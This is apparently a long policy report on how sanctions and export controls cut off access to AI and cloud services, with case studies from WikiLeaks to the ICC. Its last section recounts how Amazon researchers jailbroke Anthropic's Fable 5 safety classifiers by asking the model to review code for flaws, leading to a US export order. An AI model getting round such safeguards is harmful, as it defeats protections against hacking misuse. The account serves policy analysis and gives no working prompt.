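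President Trump ended the Syria sanctions programme on 30 June 2025, but sanctions remained on the former president Bashar al-Assad, his associates and certain others. A year later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* still omitted Syria. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a user cites the end of the embargo and asks the company to reconsider. A reply in another thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, suggests that availability also depends on legal, compliance and operational requirements. That may be right, since some export controls outlasted the sanctions, but the reply doesn't identify which requirement is keeping Syrian users out.

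### How EU and UK law differ

The EU has gone further than the United States in naming AI as a sanctioned service. In October 2025 it amended its main Russia regulation to ban the supply of AI services and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to organisations established in Russia. A European model provider must therefore refuse to serve a company in Moscow. This ban doesn't cover private individuals, so the provider could still serve a student there if it had a lawful way to take payment.

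Britain's rules describe the service differently but may reach more people. Since December 2022 they have banned providing IT consultancy and design services to anyone "connected with Russia", which includes individuals living there. A human consultant's advice on setting up a company's network would clearly count, but a chatbot subscription is harder to classify, even if the customer asks it the same questions.

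The three systems also treat the Dubai firm differently. EU guidance adds the 30% and 25% stakes together, as OFAC does. Britain generally doesn't add them unless the two owners act jointly, but it also asks whether either man controls the company in practice. An American provider with a London subsidiary may have to apply both the American and British tests to the same customer, and the simplest policy is to refuse anyone who fails either.

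### What people in embargoed countries lose

In October 2026, Iranians who opened the ChatGPT app began to see a message that their country was not supported. Iran had long been excluded, but according to Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), which relays a report by the Iranian agency Fars, the country's communications ministry had been using workarounds in the network to let people use the app from Iranian addresses, and these had apparently stopped working.

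The earlier traffic was large enough to distort a world ranking of ChatGPT use. Azerbaijan rose to third place after Iranian internet traffic began to pass through it, according to Digiato's *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT* (2026). Those users depended on their own government as well as on OpenAI, because the ministry's workaround kept the app available to them.

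Iranians have lost access to more than chatbots. Behzad Akbari, a deputy communications minister, said that US sanctions had closed about 30% of the internet's main sites and services to Iranians, including cloud services and tools for programming, graphics and education. Gooya News doesn't explain how this figure was calculated, and the Iranian government, which blocks many foreign sites itself, has an interest in blaming the US. But his list suggests that students, programmers and designers suffer most, and few of them have any connection to the people OFAC has blocked.

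Some of this exclusion goes beyond what the law requires. Jafarbeklou (2026), in *The Right to Science Under Siege*, attributes the isolation of Iranian academics partly to overcompliance, since General License D-2 was supposed to keep educational platforms and communication tools available. Jafarbeklou, a legal researcher in Iran, writes as an advocate, but UC San Diego's *Overview of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026) shows how such caution spreads. It tells staff to consult the export control office before engaging in any manner, even remotely, with people in Iran, and a professor may choose not to answer a student's email rather than consult the office first.

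The exclusions can also affect people outside unsupported countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that customers who have been online in an unsupported country may still see the error after they return home, until they clear their browser's cookies. Using a payment method from an unsupported country also leads to a block, so a Syrian student in Berlin could be blocked for paying with a Syrian bank card.

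### Which exclusions does the law demand?

The three big American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all leave Iran off their lists of supported countries. The Iranian site rgb.ir reports that Anthropic omits it from the lists for both its API and the Claude app, and that Google omits it from the list for the Gemini API and its developer tool, AI Studio. These omissions don't show that the law forbids every use. Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to a combination of "legal, regulatory, and security risks", and OpenAI publishes only the places it supports.

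OpenAI serves some countries under partial sanctions and excludes others, so partial sanctions don't explain its choices. In a fact sheet on humanitarian aid, OFAC (2023) gave Nicaragua, Iraq, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen as examples of places with targeted sanctions, and ChatGPT is available in all five. Belarus and Venezuela are not under a full embargo either, yet OpenAI excludes them. For Venezuela, OFAC even lists a general licence for internet communications, as it does for Russia and parts of occupied Ukraine.

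The table compares ChatGPT's June 2026 list with US sanctions only. OpenAI may also stay out of a country because of export controls, local law or security concerns, and it cannot serve blocked customers in any country.

| Place | Main US sanctions | On ChatGPT's list? | Do US sanctions demand a blanket exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Embargo | No | Yes, unless an exemption or licence applies |
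| North Korea | Embargo | No | Yes, unless an exemption or licence applies |
| Iran | Embargo, with an internet licence | No | Probably not for every use |
| Crimea and occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk | Embargo, with internet licences | Ukraine is listed "with certain exceptions" | Probably not for every use |
| Syria | Embargo ended in 2025; some people and groups still blocked | No | No |
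| Russia | Blocked persons, sector bans and bans on some cloud services | No | No, but they bar some customers and services |
| Belarus | Blocked persons and limited financial bans | No | No |
| Venezuela | Government and other blocked persons, with an internet licence | No | No |
| China and Hong Kong | Blocked persons and investment limits | No | No |
| Nicaragua, Iraq, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen | Targeted sanctions | Yes | No |

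## What happened when payment and cloud companies cut off customers?

Payment and software companies were cutting off customers for legal and political reasons years before AI developers did. Since 2010 they have dropped an Indian oil refiner, a war crimes prosecutor and a website that published leaked documents, and Adobe once planned to close almost every account in Venezuela. Some of these companies were following a government's order as they interpreted it. Others acted on a letter addressed to somebody else, or on their own terms of service. Customers who got their service back usually needed a US licence or a lawsuit. The customers who coped best already had a replacement ready.

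### WikiLeaks and the card companies

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, began releasing classified US diplomatic cables. PayPal stopped processing donations to it within a week. In a notice dated Friday 3 December, PayPal cited its rule against using the service to promote illegal activity, according to Picayune Item's *PayPal cuts WikiLeaks from money flow* (2010). By Saturday donors could no longer pay through PayPal. Visa Europe and Mastercard followed, and Amazon and the Swiss bank PostFinance also cut ties with WikiLeaks, according to the BBC's *PayPal says it stopped Wikileaks payments on US letter*.

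No public order required any of this, and PayPal's explanation changed during the week. On 8 December a vice-president, Osama Bedier, told a conference that PayPal had acted after a State Department letter described WikiLeaks' activities as illegal. RNZ's *PayPal says it cut WikiLeaks on US advice* (2010) reports that the State Department's spokesman denied that the department had written to PayPal. MPR News' *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks* (2010) reports that the department had sent the letter to WikiLeaks and PayPal had only seen it, so both men may have been right. A day later PayPal's general counsel wrote that government pressure had played no part. PayPal released the money still in the account but refused further donations (Governance Now's *PayPal releases WikiLeaks funds, restricts account* (2010)).

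WikiLeaks claimed that the blockade cut its payments by 95%, a figure that Computerworld's *WikiLeaks wins credit card bout* repeats without confirming. In 2011 it tried to get around the blockade through DataCell, an Icelandic hosting company, which signed a contract in June with Valitor, the local partner of Visa and Mastercard, to process card donations. Finextra's *Icelandic court orders Valitor to process WikiLeaks donations* reports that Valitor tested and opened the payment gateway, then promptly closed it.

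DataCell sued, and in July 2012 a district court ordered Valitor to reopen the gateway. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the order in April 2013. Valitor had 15 days to comply or pay 800,000 kronur (about $6,800) a day. The court called Valitor's refusal "baseless" and held the company to its contract, according to American Banker's *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments*. The blog Cyberianz (2019), relaying Icelandic news reports, wrote that a Reykjavik court ordered Valitor in 2019 to pay DataCell and WikiLeaks' publishing company 1.2 billion kronur (about $10 million). It added that Valitor planned to appeal.

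The judges were enforcing a contract between two Icelandic companies. Their ruling didn't oblige PayPal, or Visa's and Mastercard's partners in other countries, to do anything, and it came 22 months after DataCell signed its contract. Valitor had refused to process DataCell's payments because DataCell had agreed to collect money for a customer, WikiLeaks.

### Visa and Mastercard leave Russia

On 5 March 2022, nine days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations. Western sanctions at the time covered particular Russian banks, but the two companies left the whole market. Visa gave its partners in Russia a few days to wind down, after which Visa cards issued in Russia would no longer work abroad and foreign ones would no longer work in Russia (Visa, 2022).

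Inside Russia, people kept paying with their Visa and Mastercard cards. The central bank promised that cards from Russian banks would work normally there until they expired, according to The Moscow Times' *Visa, Mastercard Suspend Operations in Russia* (2022). Sberbank, the largest lender, told customers they could still withdraw cash, send transfers and shop online at Russian stores.

Russia had been preparing for this since 2014, when Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks that the US had sanctioned after the annexation of Crimea. It then built a national payment system, and from 2015 it routed domestic card payments through it. When a shopper in Moscow pays with a Visa card, the shop's bank sends the request to the national system, which passes it to the shopper's bank. The payment doesn't use Visa's network, so Visa's withdrawal can't stop it. If the same shopper tries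 the card in Istanbul, the payment has to go through Visa's network, so it fails.

The suspension therefore most harmed people who needed to pay across the border. They included foreigners in Russia who had only a foreign card and Russians abroad, some of whom had just left because they opposed the war. Neither group had any special connection with the Russian government.

### GitHub in Iran and Adobe in Venezuela

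In July 2019, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for storing and sharing code, restricted private repositories (projects that only invited people can see) and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. It left public repositories open. One developer in Crimea lost access to his private code, apparently without warning, according to a Verge report reproduced by Techyes.

GitHub may have drawn this line because of the internet licence for Iran. In 2019 the licence still covered only personal communications, and a student's public project was easier to defend as personal communication than a company's private code.

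GitHub then applied to OFAC for its own licence. On 5 January 2021, about 17 months after the restrictions began, GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that it could offer Iranians all its free and paid services, for both individuals and organisations. It began restoring the affected accounts and sought similar licences for Crimea and Syria, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Secures License To Operate In Iran* (2021). The licence applied only to GitHub, so a rival code host would have had to apply separately or wait for OFAC's broader General License D-2 in 2022.

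The Center for Human Rights in Iran, which campaigns against the Iranian government, argues in *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) that when American services withdraw, Iranians must largely rely on domestic tools that the state can monitor and censor. The group considered activists most at risk.

Adobe's plan for Venezuela went much further. On 5 August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which blocked the property of the Venezuelan government. In early October Adobe told its Venezuelan customers that it would deactivate all their accounts, free and paid, at the end of the month, except on Behance, a site where designers show their work. Adobe read the order as a ban on nearly all dealings between American companies and individuals in Venezuela. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order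 (update)* (2019) pointed out that the order concerned the government, not relationships with private citizens.

Adobe also told customers that the order prevented it from refunding them. Within days, it promised refunds by the end of the month to everyone who had bought directly from it, according to The Register (2019). It told PetaPixel (2019) that it was working with its resellers to provide refunds too. The order hadn't changed, so Adobe's first reading had been stricter than necessary, at least on refunds.

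Before the month ended, Adobe announced that the US government had granted it a licence for all its Digital Media products in Venezuela (Silicon UK's *Adobe Restores Services For Venezuela*). It gave users 90 days free and promised to restore access within a week to anyone who had already lost it. According to Adobe's help page, enterprise licences had never been at risk. The cut-off had therefore threatened private designers, who were least likely to be part of the Venezuelan government, while sparing larger customers.

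Some people outside Venezuela also had trouble. Adobe advised them to check and correct the country in their account address, according to a news report reposted by MacSurfer. The report also said that customers could no longer buy Adobe's main programs in a shop. Adobe could cut off subscribers, but not a designer who had an old copy of Photoshop on a disc.

### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutes war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison.

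In May 2025 court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. His British bank accounts were also frozen. *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reports that two US-based human rights groups stopped working with the court, and that employees at one of them no longer answered emails from court officials.

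Microsoft (2025) acknowledged "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services" but denied ever ceasing or suspending its services to the court. The company had been in touch with the court since February. Its statements are compatible with what the staff said, since one person can lose an account while his employer keeps its contract, but they do not establish who disabled the account.

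Microsoft's later explanations didn't settle that question. In June 2025 it described the suspension as a decision made in consultation with the court (Satariano and Smialek, 2025). In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's access. When an MP objected that Khan had lost access "because you did that", Milward answered "We did", but added that the court controls which of its own staff have working accounts (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft afterwards apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

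Even if the court's own administrator disabled the email account, the court was not free to choose. Microsoft is a US company and could not lawfully keep serving a person under sanctions, so the court would have had to weigh keeping one man's account against problems with everyone else's email.

### The court changes its software

The International Criminal Court began leaving Microsoft before the United States sanctioned it as an institution. In autumn 2025 it decided to replace Microsoft 365 with openDesk, a European open-source office suite, on about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025).

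Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software by September 2026 to prepare for further sanctions. A day earlier, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) had reported that it was Microsoft that stopped working with the court. The Dutch account fits better with the court's plan from the previous year, but neither report rules out that both sides wanted to end the relationship.

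The court found it harder to find European suppliers than to choose European software. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and secure email company, declined contracts with the court because it feared US sanctions, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Secondary sanctions could apply to ProcoliX even though it isn't American, and a small cloud company might not survive losing its American suppliers or bank.

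On 9 October 2026 the Treasury added the whole International Criminal Court to the Specially Designated Nationals list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to cut off the court's resources and cripple "its ability to operate". OFAC issued four general licences the same day, which are summarised in Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One permits, for 180 days, the activities needed to keep the court running. Others cover its pension plan, detainees and information technology.

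Press reports differ over what this means for technology companies. Quell's *'Piece by piece'* (2026) reports that American businesses have six months to end their ties with the court. But the technology licence is separate from the 180-day one, and its title, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), refers to "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), citing the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, reports that this licence has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining enterprise software for the court. Sputnik is Russian state media, but the licence's title supports its claim that enterprise software is covered.

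The court can therefore keep buying some American technology for as long as the Treasury allows. OFAC suspended five of its Iran licences in one day in August 2026 and could do the same here. *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes the 180 days as an ultimatum to the court and its supporters. An earlier interview, *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), quotes the scholar Benjamin Thorne as suggesting that Washington may see the court as "an institutional pilot", which would make its experience relevant to other international bodies.

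### An Indian refinery and a European law

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its petrol stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of a package against Russia. Microsoft cut off Nayara's Outlook email, Teams accounts and other cloud services around 22 July, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Restores Services to Nayara Energy Ahead of Delhi High Court Hearing*.

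Nayara called the suspension abrupt and complained that it had lost access to its own data and to tools it had fully paid for (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)). It also argued that neither US nor Indian law required the cut-off. That was a strong argument for an Indian customer of an American company, but it didn't settle the matter, because Microsoft also has subsidiaries, staff and data centres in the EU, where it must comply with EU sanctions.

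Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an order restoring the services. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored everything two days later, shortly before the hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Microsoft told reporters it was in talks with the EU about "service continuity" for Nayara, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025).

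Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025) reports that the case then closed in Nayara's favour, with permission to return to court if the problem recurred. Because Microsoft had already restored services, the court never had to decide whether an American vendor may apply European sanctions to an Indian customer.

Nayara's problems went beyond the software dispute. It cut production because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it was running out of places to store fuel (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025)). The lawsuit got the company's email restored but couldn't solve its shipping problems.

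### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's most selective cut-off did not involve sanctions. After reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services in Gaza, the company said in May 2025 that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people there (Microsoft, 2025). On 6 August, The Guardian published more specific allegations about one military unit, and Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August.

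On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry after its review found that the unit was using cloud and AI products to help carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians, according to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025). Smith, the company's president, presents this as a business decision in a message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025): "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company."

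Like other customers, the ministry had accepted terms that forbid uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* explains that the company and its outside lawyers relied on Microsoft's own business records, without opening the ministry's files, and found evidence that supported elements of The Guardian's reporting.

This method protects a customer's privacy but limits what a vendor can learn. Business records might show how much storage a unit rents and which AI services it pays for, but they don't contain the recordings stored there. The vendor needed a newspaper's sources to connect the records to the recordings. A military customer that attracted no press attention might have kept its services.

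### The cases compared

| Case | Who prompted the cut-off | What stopped | Notice | Others affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | No public order; a State Department letter to WikiLeaks | Donations by PayPal and card | Little or none | DataCell, its Icelandic payment partner | PayPal released the balance within a week; an Icelandic court ordered Valitor to resume in 2013 |
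| Russia, 2022 | The card companies, after the invasion | Russian cards abroad and foreign cards in Russia | A few days | Russians abroad and foreign visitors | Domestic payments continued on a national system |
| GitHub, 2019 | US sanctions, as GitHub read them | Private repositories and paid accounts | Apparently none | Ordinary developers | US licence for Iran in January 2021 |
| Adobe, 2019 | US order against Venezuela's government | Planned closure of nearly all accounts | About three weeks | Private customers, and some users outside Venezuela | US licence the same month |
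| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US sanctions on Karim Khan | His Microsoft account | Talks from February; account lost by May | Groups that worked with the court stopped doing so | The court replaced its Microsoft software |
| Nayara, 2025 | EU sanctions | Email, Teams and access to data | Apparently none | A company outside the EU | Restored in about eight days, after a lawsuit |
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Press reports and Microsoft's review | Some cloud and AI services | Public review for about six weeks | None reported | Microsoft disabled the services under its own terms |

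These famous cases probably aren't typical. News outlets seldom report on a shopkeeper in Caracas who loses a software subscription, or a company that gets its account back after a phone call.

### Did companies go further than the law?

Adobe planned to cut off nearly everyone in the country, although the order it cited applied only to the government. Visa and Mastercard also went well beyond the sanctions, which covered particular banks, but they did so openly and didn't claim that the law required it.

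Khan's case is different because the sanctions named him, and Microsoft went on serving the rest of the court. Other organisations overcomplied, including the human rights group whose staff stopped answering emails and ProcoliX, which turned down the court before the court itself was under sanctions. GitHub's restrictions were also milder than Adobe's, since it kept the public part of its service open in the same countries.

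Nayara is harder to classify because Microsoft restored its services while the EU sanctions remained in force. Either Microsoft had cut off more than it needed to, or it found a lawful way to resume service during those eight days, perhaps by serving Nayara without its European staff and servers. Microsoft hasn't published enough for an outsider to tell which.

In all of these cases, the company decided how far the cut-off went, usually before any court or regulator had considered the question. Some companies went further than the law required, while those that cut off WikiLeaks and the Israeli unit had no legal order to do so.

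### How customers got their service back

GitHub and Adobe restored access under licences, while Nayara and DataCell went to court. Microsoft restored Nayara's service two days after the Delhi court's notice, and Adobe had its licence within the month. GitHub's users in Iran waited 17 months, and DataCell waited nearly two years for its final ruling.

A lawsuit works best for a customer with money, a contract and a helpful local court. Nayara had all of these, and Microsoft has a large business in India to protect. A Venezuelan designer paying a monthly subscription would have found it much harder to sue Adobe in California. A licence was the better hope for such customers, but it depended on the vendor deciding that a small, difficult market was worth the legal fees.

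Complaints alone sometimes helped. PayPal released WikiLeaks' balance and Adobe reversed its decision on refunds without a licence or a ruling, but neither company restored service at that point. A licence can also come before a cut-off. OFAC published its technology licence for the ICC on the same day as the sanctions, so American software companies had no need to interrupt service.

### Why some customers had a substitute

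Russia had the best substitute because it had spent years building one. It could also require every bank in the country to connect to the new system, a power few customers have. But it could replace only the part of the service that ran inside its borders.

The ICC had about a year between its decision to adopt openDesk and the sanctions on the whole institution. A sudden cut-off in May 2025 could have been far worse. Khan's move to Proton Mail needed much less preparation because anyone can open a new email account in minutes and write to the same people.

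WikiLeaks had no replacement ready when payment companies cut it off in 2010. A press-freedom group started collecting donations on its behalf in 2012, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Beyond blockade*. Iranian programmers had domestic alternatives to American services, but using them could expose their work to the state.

A substitute also has to be willing to serve the customer, as the ProcoliX case shows. Europeans who hope to escape American control by buying from European companies may not escape it, because a supplier that needs dollars, American chips or American customers can fear US sanctions almost as much as Microsoft does.

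### When a vendor's terms have the effect of sanctions

WikiLeaks lost its main ways of receiving money, much as it would have if OFAC had sanctioned it, although no court had found that it broke the law. PayPal relied only on its own acceptable use policy to cut WikiLeaks off. Microsoft likewise used its terms to withdraw services from part of a US ally's military.

Sanctions bind every US person, whereas a vendor's terms bind only that vendor's customers. If PayPal had acted alone, donors could have used a card. The blockade became serious because several large companies acted within days of one another and few others could process international payments. A vendor's terms are most like sanctions in markets with very few vendors.

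A company under sanctions can ask OFAC for a licence or challenge the listing, but a customer dropped by a vendor must persuade the vendor to restore service or sue for breach of contract, and vendors write their contracts to give themselves wide discretion. DataCell won because the Icelandic courts found no good reason for Valitor's refusal. If the contract had let Valitor end the service for any reason with a week's notice, DataCell's case would probably have been much weaker.

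### How a hosted AI model differs

PayPal held WikiLeaks' money, GitHub held developers' code, and Microsoft held Nayara's data. Most customers of a hosted model keep less property with the provider. An API customer that has saved the model's answers might lose only a little prepaid credit. But a person who uses a chatbot's website may have years of conversations on the provider's servers, and a company that has paid to adapt a model to its own work generally can't take the adapted model with it. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, which covers conversations but not an adapted model.

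Switching can also be technically simple. A company can change AI models without anyone else's agreement, whereas a new card network is useless until shops and banks accept it. The ICC's *EOI 135082 AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway* (August 2026) invited suppliers to express interest in providing frontier models through a gateway or router, which is software that directs each of a customer's requests to one of several providers. If one provider cut off the court, staff could send their next request to another with little or no change to their own programs.

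The new model may do the job less well, however, which makes a cut-off from AI harder to repair than the loss of an email account. Switching from Outlook to Proton Mail doesn't change the words in an email, but two models can translate the same contract differently. Suppose the Lisbon translation company processes 100,000 sentences a month, and its usual model makes a mistake in 3% of them. After a cut-off, it switches to a weaker model that makes a mistake in 9%. If each correction takes two minutes, the time spent correcting drafts rises from 100 hours a month to 300, and the increase is more than one full-time job. The company would also have to test the new model before trusting it, since it may make different kinds of mistakes.

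A gateway wouldn't solve this problem if every good model on it came from an American company. Sanctions on the court apply to all those companies, so one legal decision could remove several seemingly independent alternatives at once. The gateway's operator might also withdraw, as ProcoliX did. To keep working, the court would need at least one model it could run itself or buy from a supplier willing to take the risk.

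The October 2026 licence for the court may not cover AI models. An AI assistant built into an office suite arguably counts as "enterprise software". Direct API access to a frontier model is less certain, because the court would be buying answers from a remote system and wouldn't necessarily use any of the vendor's workplace programs. A cautious AI developer could refuse to provide that access until OFAC clarified whether the licence covers it, even if Microsoft kept supplying office software.

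A customer who loses access to a hosted model has almost nothing to fall back on. A Russian bank card kept working inside Russia until its expiry date, and an old copy of Photoshop would have run without Adobe's permission, but a hosted model stops working at the next request. If it is partway through a long task, such as checking a thousand contracts overnight, the work is left unfinished, and the staff who used to do it by hand may have moved to other jobs.

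## What happened when the United States ordered a model withheld from foreigners?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use the model or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with an extra safeguard. Officials and the company never publicly agreed on how serious the flaw that prompted the order was. No court ruled on the order.

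### The weeks before the order

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at hacking. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine several into a working attack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it first to companies that could use it to repair their own software. The programme started with 12 American partners and then added about 40 more, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*.

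Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The firm named in press reports denies any such link. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials then considered export controls but held off when Anthropic withdrew the firm's access. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had therefore already considered export controls when it later received Amazon's warning.

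Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests connected with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing someone might get round its safeguards.

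### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, soon found prompts that got round some of Fable 5's safeguards, a technique called jailbreaking. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

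It isn't clear whether Amazon ran its tests unprompted. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials say they spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

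Some later accounts, including *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter. On Axios's more detailed timeline, the 90 minutes had run out almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic then took more than four and a half hours to switch the models off.

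### What the letter required

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the "is informed" letter, a type BIS had earlier used for chips. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

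The order therefore applied to the translation company in Lisbon, the Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't bar US permanent residents, although some early reports described a rule that only citizens could use the models.

Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that he cited a risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both reports can be right if he named the danger but gave no evidence for it. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Lawyers dispute whether the power covers remote use of a model.

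### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said it couldn't verify nationality in real time, and an improvised check wouldn't have been good enough. Suppose Anthropic had asked its users in the United States to tick a box confirming that they were citizens or permanent residents. If a million people had ticked it and 2% were wrong, 20,000 foreign persons would still have been using the models, and each could have exposed the company to a penalty.

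The shutdown may also have been what officials wanted. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. That fits what David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that weekend. He said the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls reluctantly when he refused.

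On this account, Anthropic's inability to tell which users were foreigners was useful to the government. Export controls are aimed at foreigners and don't normally let officials stop an American company from serving Americans. This order mentioned only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no practical way to obey it for only some customers. Had the company been able to check everyone's status that evening, it could have kept Fable 5 running for a large part of its American market, and officials would have needed a different tool to cut off those customers.

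### How serious was the jailbreak?

Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same night, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It had turned up a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws.

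Anthropic's later account added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This part of Amazon's finding best supports the officials, since an attacker needs to know how to exploit a flaw as well as where it is. But every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Security teams also routinely write such "proofs of concept" to understand and fix flaws, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes.

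Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but outside experts mostly took its side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, though presumably few had seen the report.

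The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, while officials seem to have worried more that anyone had got past the safeguards on a model capable of far worse. Even if the jailbreak had produced little of concern, the same method might unlock more dangerous capabilities. This also explains why officials left GPT-5.5 alone even though it could find the same flaws. One of them told Axios that other models didn't reach the level Mythos had set, so in the officials' view those models had no comparably dangerous capabilities to protect.

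Anthropic replies that separate safeguards protect the dangerous capabilities. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within that margin. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but it hasn't published them. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak found, but doesn't show how much further a skilled attacker could have taken the method.

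### The report of Chinese access

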